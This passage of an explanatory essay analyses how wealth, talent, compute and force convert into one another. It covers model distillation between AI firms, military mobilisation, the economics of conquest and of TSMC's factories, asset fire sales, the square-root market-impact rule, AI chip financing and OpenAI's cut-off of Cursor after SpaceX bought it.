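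These prices fit the view that much of the valuable know-how is in people's heads, but they don't prove it. An employer may also be paying for talent that has yet to produce anything, for a name that attracts other recruits, or to keep someone away from a rival. Meta's largest deal combined several of these motives. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, came to run Meta's AI work. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, then moved to cut back their business with it.

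Arrow's paradox also applies to hiring. A researcher can't prove the value of what she knows without revealing it, which confidentiality agreements may forbid, so employers rely on her published work and reputation. They also can't keep her knowledge if she leaves, a risk they don't face with chips they buy. Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers had left Meta less than a month after joining and returned to OpenAI.

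### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model without hiring anyone or obtaining the weights, by training its own model on the competitor's answers to its questions. This method is called distillation. DeepSeek showed how well it can work by training a much smaller model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's own R1 model. The small model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

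Absorptive capacity matters here too. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and very little of its factual knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation. Alibaba's model started out much stronger than theirs, which probably explains a good part of the difference in results.

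American developers say that rivals are doing this to them on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and neither statement shows how much the rivals' models improved as a result.

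Distillation illustrates Arrow's point that using information reveals it. A company that sells a model's answers is also selling material for training a competitor. It can limit this by banning suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024, partly for competitive reasons. But hiding the reasoning gives honest customers less for their money, and the company can't prevent distillation entirely unless it stops selling the answers.

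AI developers have themselves taken knowledge without paying for it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

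## From wealth to military power and physical control

A government that knows how to design a weapon still has to pay for it, manufacture it and train people to use it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes latent power from military power in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). A state's latent power is the wealth, population and technology it could use to build military force. Its military power is the force it has already built, above all its army. Around 2000, Japan had the world's second-largest economy, but Mearsheimer didn't consider it a great power, because its forces were small and it relied on the United States for protection.

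### The steps between an economy and an army

The state first has to tax its people, and some economies leave much less to tax than others. Britain and Russia had similar total output for most of the century before 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew. Suppose two countries each produce goods worth 100 a year. If people in one need 80 to live on and people in the other need 40, the first can spare at most 20 for war and the second 60. Mearsheimer calls the part a state can spend on its forces "mobilizable wealth". He thinks Russia's shortage of it largely explains its defeats in the Crimean War, the war with Japan in 1904–05 and the First World War.

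Industry then has to turn the money into weapons, and the armed forces have to turn recruits and weapons into units that can fight. Rulers sometimes obstruct this on purpose. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) describes how leaders who fear a coup may purge officers, promote officers for loyalty rather than ability, and stop units from communicating with one another. These measures protect the ruler from a coup but make the army worse at fighting other armies.

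Doctrine, or how an army plans to use its forces, can matter as much as their size. In 1940 Germany defeated British and French armies about as large and strong as its own by concentrating its tanks and breaking through quickly. Will, the readiness to keep fighting despite a war's losses and expense, is the hardest of these things to judge in advance.

A failure at any step can waste everything before it. Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with 449,000 men against 211,000 in the Russian front line, and his troops were better. The Russians won no major battle, but they retreated and burned what they left behind. Heat, disease, desertion and then winter caused much of the French army's losses, and by January Napoleon had 93,000 soldiers left to fight the Russians.

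### American mobilisation, 1939–1944

The United States in the Second World War is probably the best-documented case of a rich country turning its wealth into military force. The figures below come from official American statistics.

| Year | People in the armed forces | Defence spending | Share of national output | Aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 334,000 | Under $2 billion | Under 2% | 5,900 |
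| 1940 | 458,000 | $1.7 billion | 1.7% | 12,800 |
| 1941 | 1.8 million | $6.4 billion | 5.6% | 26,300 |
| 1942 | 3.9 million | $25.7 billion | 17.8% | 47,800 |
| 1943 | 9.0 million | $66.7 billion | 37.0% | 85,900 |
| 1944 | 11.5 million | $79.1 billion | 37.8% | 96,300 |

(The first three columns of figures use years ending on 30 June. Aircraft are for calendar years and include civilian ones.)

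The American armed forces grew 34-fold in five years, and annual spending rose more than 40-fold between 1940 and 1944. Mearsheimer puts the total American cost of the Second World War at about $306 billion, roughly three times the country's output in 1940.

The buildup was large, but it took years. France fell in June 1940, and Congress voted the next month for a vast expansion of the navy, but military spending didn't level off until 1943. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in April 1941, delivered the first complete bombers in the autumn of 1942, and reached its target of one an hour only in 1944. The United States could have afforded far more aircraft in 1940 than it got, but it couldn't have obtained 96,000 that year at any price.

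Few countries could expect to do as well. About 17% of American workers were unemployed in 1939 and about 1% in 1944, so many of the new soldiers and factory workers had been out of work. Total output nearly doubled, so civilians could keep consuming while the military took more than a third of it. Oceans also separated the country's factories from enemy bombers, and its allies did much of the fighting while it prepared. A state under attack with full employment would get less military force for its money and have less time to build it.

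### Indices of national power

According to Beckley, the measure researchers use most to compare many countries is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. In 2012 it gave China about 22% of world capability and the United States about 14%. This is hard to believe, because the United States had ten large aircraft carriers that year and China had just commissioned its first. China ranks so high because the index includes both total and urban population, which counts people twice, and gives a ton of steel the same weight whether it goes into a bridge or a submarine.

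Mearsheimer uses different measures of wealth, one component of latent power, for different periods because he finds no simple, reliable indicator that covers all the years from 1792 to 2000. For 1816 to 1960 he gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy use, and after 1960 he uses gross national product.

Ray Cline, the intelligence official who called war the "true end game", tried to include intentions as well. His 1975 formula adds up points for population and territory, the economy and the armed forces, then multiplies the total by the sum of a score for strategy and a score for will. Baldwin reports that it gave the United States 35 units of power and gave 67.5 to the Soviet Union, which collapsed 16 years later without losing a major war. Much of the gap came from the multiplier, in which Cline gave Soviet strategy 0.8 and American strategy 0.3. If two countries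 had identical resources and each scored 0.5 for will, the one with the Soviet strategy score would be rated over 60% more powerful than the one with the American score.

Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that indices mislead when they count gross resources. A country with a billion poor people must feed, police and care for them, and he would subtract such costs from its assets. Nobody has complete accounts of these costs, so he approximates the result by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, China's economy was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but output per person was six times as high in Britain. Beckley's formula puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which fits the history much better. He found that it identified the winners of wars and disputes over two centuries more often than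 GDP alone or the CINC did.

The formula is still partly arbitrary, since the theory doesn't require giving income per person exactly the same weight as total income. Its results also depend on how one measures income. At 2023 market exchange rates, it rates Norway about six times as powerful as Indonesia, but after an adjustment for Indonesia's lower prices, it rates the two roughly equal. Like every index here, it also rates the United States far above North Vietnam.

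Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, thinks the problem is more fundamental. He has written that the standard measures are "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". He argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that armies survive only if they take cover, spread out, and have small units move on their own initiative while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Armies that can't do this lose their troops before their numbers can matter. *Military Power* (2005), a review of Biddle's book, interprets him as giving the use of forces as much weight as their size and technology. Even the most accurate forecast of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Iraq had plenty of modern tanks but used them badly.

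In his 2010 article, Beckley replies that skill of this kind comes mainly from wealth. He examined hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 and found that the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once he took development into account, culture and education made no significant difference, and democracies fought worse. The two views can be reconciled, because rich countries can afford the long training that Biddle's methods require. Biddle's theory is hard to use for prediction, since outsiders may not learn how well an army fights until it goes to war. Beckley's result is about battles, and a side can win most of them and still lose the war, as Napoleon did in Russia.

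All such tests leave out disputes settled without fighting. A government that expects to lose will often give way, so the wars that do happen are disproportionately those in which the two sides were closely matched or one of them misjudged. An index might therefore predict who has to give way better than its record in wars suggests. Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), also warns against judging influence by success alone. One country might raise the chance that another complies from 10% to 90% and still fail, while a second raises it from 80% to 90% and succeeds. A tally of wins would rate the second country higher, although the first changed the odds far more.

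### The "paradox of unrealized power"

Baldwin argues that when a country with great resources fails to get what it wants, it is more likely that the resources were unsuited to the contest than that the country used them badly, much as a great bridge hand may be useless in poker. He calls such cases "the paradox of unrealized power." Analysts usually blame a lack of skill or will, as some did after Vietnam, but Baldwin thinks the mistake is usually in their analysis.

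On this view the paradox disappears once the analyst states what the resource is supposed to achieve and against whom. Nobody can say whether an architect has enough materials without knowing whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. The other side's wishes also matter from the start, since a threat to beat a masochist will fail however skilfully the bully delivers it. Baldwin would count skill, commitment and the chance of successful conversion in the original estimate.

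Some resources are liabilities in the wrong setting. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but Baldwin points out that they hurt a country's chances of getting one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. A single measure of power that assigns every resource a positive value will get such contests wrong, because it always counts another bomb as a gain. For the same reason, Baldwin rejects the maxim that a government should always prepare for the worst. A family can save money without knowing which emergency it will face, but a government that prepares to dominate the world by force may make it harder for itself to win friends.

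Mearsheimer would object that if power means success in a particular contest, nobody can measure it until the contest is over. He prefers to define power as the resources themselves, and to use strategy, weather and resolve to explain why the stronger side sometimes loses. But an analyst can estimate the outcome of a hypothetical contest beforehand. The main drawback of Baldwin's approach is the number of estimates it needs. The political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose work he follows, thought that covering every country in every contingency would take millions of estimates, though most contingencies are too remote to bother with. For long wars of attrition, where each side tries to exhaust the other, totals of steel and manpower remain a decent guide. For most other disputes, Baldwin seems right that analysts should assume a resource works only where there is evidence that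 it does.

### Using force to bargain over other things

Robert Art, a scholar of American strategy, gave the best-known defence of the opposite view in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996). He argued that force affects matters that have nothing to do with fighting, through spillover and linkage, though he didn't claim that it is as fungible as money. Spillover occurs when military protection makes something else possible without anyone bargaining over it, such as trade between countries that no longer fear each other. Linkage occurs when a protector makes its protection depend on concessions on other issues.

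West Germany in the 1960s is a good example of linkage. American troops defended it against the Soviet Union, but keeping them there sent dollars abroad. From 1961 the West Germans agreed to offset this by buying American weapons. In 1967, when American officials were talking of bringing troops home, the head of the German central bank, Karl Blessing, promised in writing not to exchange the bank's dollars for American gold. American military strength had secured financial help from West Germany, but it secured none from France, which had its own nuclear weapons and West Germany between it and the Soviet army. President Charles de Gaulle went on exchanging dollars for gold and in 1966 took France out of NATO's military command.

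Baldwin replied to Art in *Force, Fungibility, and Influence* (1999). He argued that being useful for many purposes doesn't make force fungible, and that calling its fungibility low never meant it had none. One also has to ask how well force works compared with other means, and what must be given up to use it. The German case supports him on this. The United States could trade protection for dollars only with a government that feared invasion and had no other protector, and it had to negotiate each bargain separately, whereas money can be spent without such conditions.

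Baldwin pointed out in 1971 why force can look more effective than it is. Governments mostly use threats of force to prevent things that probably wouldn't have happened anyway. They use economic sanctions for the much harder task of making a government change course, as with the sanctions against Rhodesia's white-minority government. Threats of force will therefore have a higher success rate even if sanctions raise the odds of the desired outcome by more.

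### Conquest as a way of getting rich

Force can also take wealth directly. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied occupations that included Nazi Germany's in western Europe, Japan's in Asia and the Soviet Union's in eastern Europe. He concluded that conquerors ruthless enough to repress resistance could extract a great deal from industrial societies. His finding contradicts the view, held by many writers, that seizing a modern economy is pointless because the conqueror would destroy the wealth he wanted to take.

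Occupied France is the clearest case of a conqueror extracting wealth from a modern economy. Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for the cost of the occupation and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germans. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that payments to Germany rose from about 20% of French GDP in 1940 to more than 55% in 1943. French managers needed orders, workers needed wages, and the French state went on collecting taxes, so Germany didn't have to run the factories itself. Liberman argues that modern economies are in some ways easier to exploit than poor ones, because they produce a larger surplus and their people have more to lose by resisting.

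Resistance can still make an occupation unprofitable for a while. When French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr valley in 1923 to collect coal as reparations, German miners and officials refused to cooperate, and output collapsed. The German government paid them to stay off work, mostly by printing money, until inflation forced it to give up that September. Coal deliveries then resumed, and in Liberman's view France and Belgium ultimately made a profit.

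Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquest is no longer an effective way to gain wealth from the most advanced economies. An invader can keep a steel mill running under guard, but skilled engineers can leave or do as little work as possible. Firms spread production across many countries, so an invader who seizes one site gets only part of the process. Foreign companies also stop investing, and the restrictions a conqueror needs to control the population stifle new ideas.

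Whether an occupier gains from conquest depends on how much output survives the invasion. Suppose a region produces 100 a year, the occupier takes 40% of its output, and the occupation costs 10. If output falls to 90, the occupier takes 36 and gains 26. If the region depends on foreign parts and output falls to 20, the occupier takes 8 and loses 2. Liberman's cases come from economies of coal, steel and farming, so they can't rule out a loss in an economy based on software or chips. But nobody has occupied such an economy long enough to show that Brooks is right to expect one.

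Seizing a site does not guarantee getting its product, even in an older industry. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine in March 2022. The plant had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, but by September all six reactors had shut down. Russia controlled the plant but had hardly any electricity to sell, though it had deprived Ukraine of that supply.

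### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the most valuable test case today for turning force into compute. It makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train AI models, and China would gain that capacity if it invaded Taiwan and captured the factories intact. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Beijing research centre under the state planning agency, said China must "seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

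Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN two months later that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. That October, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, also told legislators that TSMC could not keep producing without components such as lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

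Both men had reasons to say this whether or not it was true, since it discourages an invasion and reassures customers. But the suppliers they named are real, and their governments already restrict what China can buy. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Some Americans have proposed destroying the factories. When a congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

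These statements fit Brooks's argument well, but better for some parts of the industry than others. China already runs plants that make less advanced chips and has some domestic suppliers for those plants, so it might keep Taiwan's older factories going. Many of TSMC's engineers would also still be on the island with their families, and Liberman's cases suggest that most people under occupation go to work. Even if the newest machines never ran again, the engineers' knowledge could help China's own chip makers over several years.

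An invader could also gain from the factories by depriving others of chips, even if it made none itself. Baldwin measures dependence on a supplier by how much a buyer would lose by doing without it. For Taiwan's chips that loss would be very large. In May 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that the United States bought 92% of its leading-edge chips from TSMC and that losing them to China would be devastating. Chinese companies buy from TSMC too, so China would bear part of the loss. The invader's advantage would shrink as factories elsewhere took over the work, and TSMC had begun making advanced chips in Arizona by early 2025.

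A smaller dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to take over even a maker of simple chips. In September the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, saying it feared Europe would lose technology and production. But about 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the step that makes them ready to use. China blocked exports from the packaging plant, and carmakers on several continents warned of shortages or cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

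## Losses from specialised assets, thin markets and large trades

Control of Nexperia's factories was worth much less without the packaging plants in China. Assets lose value in similar ways in legal trade, even when no government intervenes. Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves to another use or owner. It is much higher for a railway tunnel than for a delivery van.

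The economist Oliver Williamson used asset specificity to explain why companies make some things themselves and buy others, a theory he set out in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, illustrated it for UBS with a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first they compete. Once one has built there, it and the mine have to deal with each other. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

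Suppose the plant burns a million tonnes of coal a year at an agreed price of $40 a tonne, and coal from the next mine would cost $55 delivered. The mine can threaten to stop deliveries unless the power company pays more, and the company would rather pay anything up to $55 than switch. Because it can't move its plant, the company could lose up to $15 million a year. Economists call this hold-up, and the mine is exposed to it too if it has no other customer nearby. A company that expects hold-up can sign a long contract before it builds, or buy the mine, but no contract covers every dispute and a power company may lack the skills to run a mine.

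### What used equipment sells for

Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, measured the loss on specialised equipment when three large aerospace plants in southern California shut down or shrank after the Cold War. More than 1,000 buyers paid a total of $18.7 million for items ranging from milling machines to cafeteria chairs. One plant had records of the original prices of 127 of its more valuable items. These sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, adjusted for inflation and age.

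The most specialised equipment lost the most value. Profilers, which can be over 75 feet long and cut large sections of wing or fuselage, have few uses outside aerospace. Ramey and Shapiro cite a newspaper report of one that cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500. A wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour went to a company that rented it to architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only gentle winds. Aerospace companies paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment, presumably because they could use more of its features.

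Poor quality probably doesn't explain the discounts. The plants were among the last their owners closed, and people in the industry said such equipment was usually well maintained. Weak demand explains some of the loss, since the whole industry was shrinking. But losses might be even larger in other industries. An auctioneer rated aerospace equipment 10 out of 10 for how easily it could be sold to other industries, and steelmaking equipment only 2.

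*Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, covers far more industries. American companies that reorganise under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code have to estimate what their assets would fetch in a liquidation, and the paper collects these estimates for 2000 to 2018. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings and machines would fetch an estimated 35% of their book value, which is their cost minus depreciation. The estimate was over 60% in transport services and under 10% in personal services.

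| What the owner sells | Share of value recovered |
|---|---|
| A new aerospace profiler, resold at once | 17% of replacement cost |
| A new machine tool, resold at once | 38% of replacement cost |
| A new forklift, resold at once | 59% of replacement cost |
| Fixed assets, average industry | 35% of book value |
| Inventory, average industry | 44% of book value |
| All of a company's assets, sold separately | About 45% of book value |

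(The first three rows are Ramey and Shapiro's estimates and the others are Kermani and Ma's.)

Kermani and Ma found that fixed assets recover less in liquidation if they are hard to move, built to order or quick to wear out. These three features explain nearly 40% of the variation in recovery rates between industries. The bankruptcy figures are appraisals, and managers who want to keep a company running have a reason to understate liquidation values. But the appraisals are close to prices at auctions, including those Ramey and Shapiro studied.

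Recovery rates for intangible assets, such as software and patents, are less certain. Kermani and Ma report rates similar to those for fixed assets, but Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) argue in *Intangible Asset Specificity* that these rates are inflated because the recoveries include money from assets that don't appear on the balance sheet.

A buyer can avoid some of these losses by taking over the whole business. Even in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the median company was worth about twice as much in operation as its assets would have fetched if sold separately.

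### Selling when the likely buyers are short of money

Liquidity is how quickly an asset can be sold without lowering its price. Two of the aerospace plants had similar equipment, but one owner had plenty of cash and the other was heavily in debt. The owner with cash spent four months negotiating private sales before holding an auction, and aerospace companies, the buyers who paid best, bought 32% of what it sold. The indebted owner relied on auctions, and aerospace companies bought less than 5%.

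In 1992 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why a forced sale can bring a low price even if the asset is in perfect condition. The people who would pay most for an airliner are other airlines. But an airline usually has to sell because fuel prices have jumped or passengers have stopped flying, and those problems leave its competitors with no money to spare either. The aircraft then goes to a bank or a leasing company, which pays less because it can't fly the aircraft itself and may struggle to find anyone to lease it.

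Todd Pulvino tested this on sales of used aircraft. According to AQR's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, which summarises his review of 467 transactions, financial institutions bought aircraft in recessions at 30% below the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got. There was no such discount when the industry was booming. For Ramey and Shapiro, Pulvino also estimated a model like theirs, using 391 sales from a period when air travel was growing. After allowing for age, aircraft sold for about 97% of replacement cost, a statistically insignificant difference from the full amount. An airliner is useful only for flying, but many airlines can fly it, so the loss on resale depends mostly on how well those airlines are doing.

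Franks, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts*, found that airlines in financial trouble cut back on maintenance, which explains half of the discount on their aircraft. They found no evidence that the aircraft went to less productive users. If the same share applied to Pulvino's 30% discount, about 15 percentage points would reflect the aircraft's poorer condition and the other 15 would reflect selling at a bad time.

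### The square-root rule

Shares in a large company have neither problem. One share is as good as another, and thousands of people stand ready to buy. But a large enough order still moves the price against whoever places it, which traders call market impact. A simple rule describes the average effect:

price move = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

An order moves the price by Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume), where daily volatility is how much the price typically moves in a day, daily volume is how much people trade in a day, and Y is a number close to 1. Suppose Y is 1 and volatility is 2%. An order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order for 25% of it moves the price by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. The second order is 25 times as large but moves the price only five times as far.

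One explanation is that few people offer shares very close to the current price, because anyone willing to sell there has usually done so already. Suppose one share is on offer a cent above the current price, two at two cents above, three at three cents, and so on. Buying everything within ten cents takes 55 shares and buying everything within 20 cents takes 210, so moving the price twice as far takes roughly four times as many shares.

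The total cost still grows faster than the order, because the buyer pays the higher price on more shares. Traders split large orders into many small ones, and the price follows the same square-root curve while they are buying, so on average they pay about two-thirds of the final price move. If people trade $1 billion of a share each day, the $10 million order costs an extra 0.13%, or about $13,000. The $250 million order is 25 times as large, but its extra cost is 0.67%, or about $1.7 million, which is 125 times as much.

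The evidence for the rule is unusually good for a social science. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They split the data into two periods and obtained 2,299 measurements for individual stocks. Under the rule, the price move grows with the order size raised to the power 0.5. The measured exponent averaged 0.489 and varied between stocks about as much as chance would produce. The average value of Y was 0.84.

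Other markets give similar results. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovers the rule for European stock-index futures across a 10,000-fold range of order sizes, and also for stocks in Paris. For the smallest orders, the price may move in direct proportion to size. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with an error range of 0.32 to 0.66. That study had to guess which trades belonged to the same order, and correcting for this halves its estimate of Y from 0.69 to 0.34.

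Researchers agree less about why the rule holds. One possibility is that large buyers know something, and the price rises as others work out what it is. But *The "double" square-root law* (2025) shuffled traders' identities in the Tokyo data, grouping unrelated trades into imaginary orders, and found that these had the same impact as real orders. This suggests that trades move the price even if they reveal nothing. A newer explanation, by Bonart, derives the rule from the random movement of prices. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that the derivation doesn't explain why buying should push the price up rather than down.

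For a very large holding, the rule is only a rough guide. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in a company whose daily volume is $500 million. Her holding equals 20 days' volume. With Y at 1 and volatility at 2%, the rule predicts that selling it all would lower the price by 2% × √20, or about 9%. She would receive about $600 million less than the holding's market value. The real loss could be much larger, because her sale is far larger than the orders researchers usually study, and other investors might take it as bad news.

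An investor's own buying can also inflate their fortune. By March 2021 the American investor Bill Hwang had used borrowed money to buy so much of a few companies that his purchases pushed up their prices. His firm, Archegos, was worth about $35 billion on paper. When some of the shares fell and his banks sold the rest to recover their loans, nearly all of that value disappeared within days.

The round-trip loss depends on the size of the trade as well as on what is traded, so a fortune's market value overstates what it can buy at once. Owners can get around this by selling over months, borrowing against their shares or paying for a purchase with shares.

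### AI chips as property and as collateral

By Kermani and Ma's criteria, a single AI chip should resell fairly well because it is cheap to ship relative to its price and can run almost any model. The largest systems are less flexible. Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh well over a tonne, need liquid cooling and draw about 120 kilowatts, so only a data centre built for such equipment can use one. Age is the biggest risk to the resale value of both, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity.

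Rental prices show how hard that risk is to judge. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 by late 2024. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the next generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and its relatives. Rents kept falling for a while. But according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because demand for compute had outgrown the supply of new chips. If a chip is rented out 80% of the time, that increase is worth about $4,600 a year to an owner who may have paid $30,000 for it.

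Resale prices are harder to establish. Most published figures are asking prices for single cards or servers, and an owner selling 10,000 chips in a month could not count on getting those prices. Chips also don't trade continuously on an exchange with thousands of buyers, so the square-root rule may not apply. A customer renting thousands of chips for several years may even pay less per chip than one renting eight for a weekend, because the owner can plan around the contract.

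Lenders nevertheless accept chips as collateral. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023 and arranged a further $7.5 billion in 2024. In March 2026 it announced an investment-grade loan of up to $8.5 billion. The lenders also have a claim on what CoreWeave's customers have agreed to pay, and a contract with a large, solvent company may be better security than the chips.

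Shleifer and Vishny's argument applies to such loans. Suppose a lender is still owed $45 million on chips that cost $100 million. If the borrower fails because of its own mistakes while compute is scarce, the chips might sell for $60 million, enough to repay the lender in full. If the borrower fails because demand for AI has collapsed, the companies that would normally buy its chips will have idle chips and debts of their own. If the chips then recovered only 28%, as the aerospace equipment did, the lender would get $28 million and lose $17 million.

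Nvidia has partly protected CoreWeave against such a slump. In September 2025, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, it agreed to pay until 2032 for any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. But a slump that left CoreWeave with idle chips would also hurt Nvidia's sales.

A company or an AI agent that rents its chips avoids the loss on resale because it can stop paying, but it depends on an owner who can refuse to renew the lease.

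### SpaceX buys Cursor and loses a supplier

Developers who rent access to another company's AI model take a similar risk. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, let programmers choose among models from several AI companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

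The price for Anysphere was $60 billion, all of it in SpaceX shares, according to Shah and Kalia (2026). That was about 2% of SpaceX's market value of $2.64 trillion at the time. Paying in shares meant SpaceX didn't have to sell $60 billion of them for cash. The risk of moving the market passed to Anysphere's owners, who would push the share price down if they all sold at once.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI would also withhold future models from Cursor in the meantime.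 Cursor's right to use OpenAI's models was therefore worth much less under SpaceX's ownership.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. But OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex, and IDC expects the decision to strengthen it (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026). Both Musk's record and the competition with Codex may well have played a part.

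Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at a few days' notice after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. OpenAI never completed the purchase, so the prospect of a new owner was enough to make Windsurf lose that access.

The loss to Cursor is only partial. IDC notes that programmers with their own OpenAI accounts can still use OpenAI's supported models in Cursor. SpaceX can also build its own model, as Williamson's theory would suggest, and had been training one jointly with Cursor for months before the purchase. If programmers like that model as much as OpenAI's, SpaceX will lose little from the cut-off, but matching OpenAI means spending far more on chips and researchers than Cursor paid for access.

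## Exchange rates among money, compute and AI capability

To replace OpenAI's models, SpaceX has to turn money into chips and chips into a better model. If programmers pay for that model, SpaceX can use the revenue to buy more chips. Every large AI developer is trying to keep this cycle going, and enough figures came out in 2026 to estimate a rough exchange rate for each step.

### What a dollar buys

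At its peak an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The rise in its rent from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026 therefore cut what a dollar bought by 28%, from about 2.1 × 10^18 operations to 1.5 × 10^18. (Large training runs usually get less than half of the peak.)

Over longer periods the rate improves because newer chips do more work per dollar, by roughly 30% a year according to the research institute Epoch AI. So a shortage reversed about a year of progress in five months, at least for customers renting that chip.

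High prices should eventually bring in more supply, but some inputs take years to expand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Data centres also need electricity, and by the end of 2025 GE Vernova had gas turbine orders stretching into 2029. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

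Money can buy some speed. In 2024 xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. But both already existed, and the supply of such factories and turbines is limited.

The rate also depends on who is buying. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, changing the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. A Chinese company can still rent chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones, usually at a higher price or with less certainty of keeping them. Like Walzer's blocked exchanges, the controls often make converting money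 into compute more expensive without stopping it.

### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic's finances, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, show that demand grew faster than the company could add compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It would therefore have ordered much of its compute for the second quarter of 2026 when its revenue was under $800 million a quarter. Its revenue in that second quarter was $11.6 billion, and Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more than it had the compute to supply.

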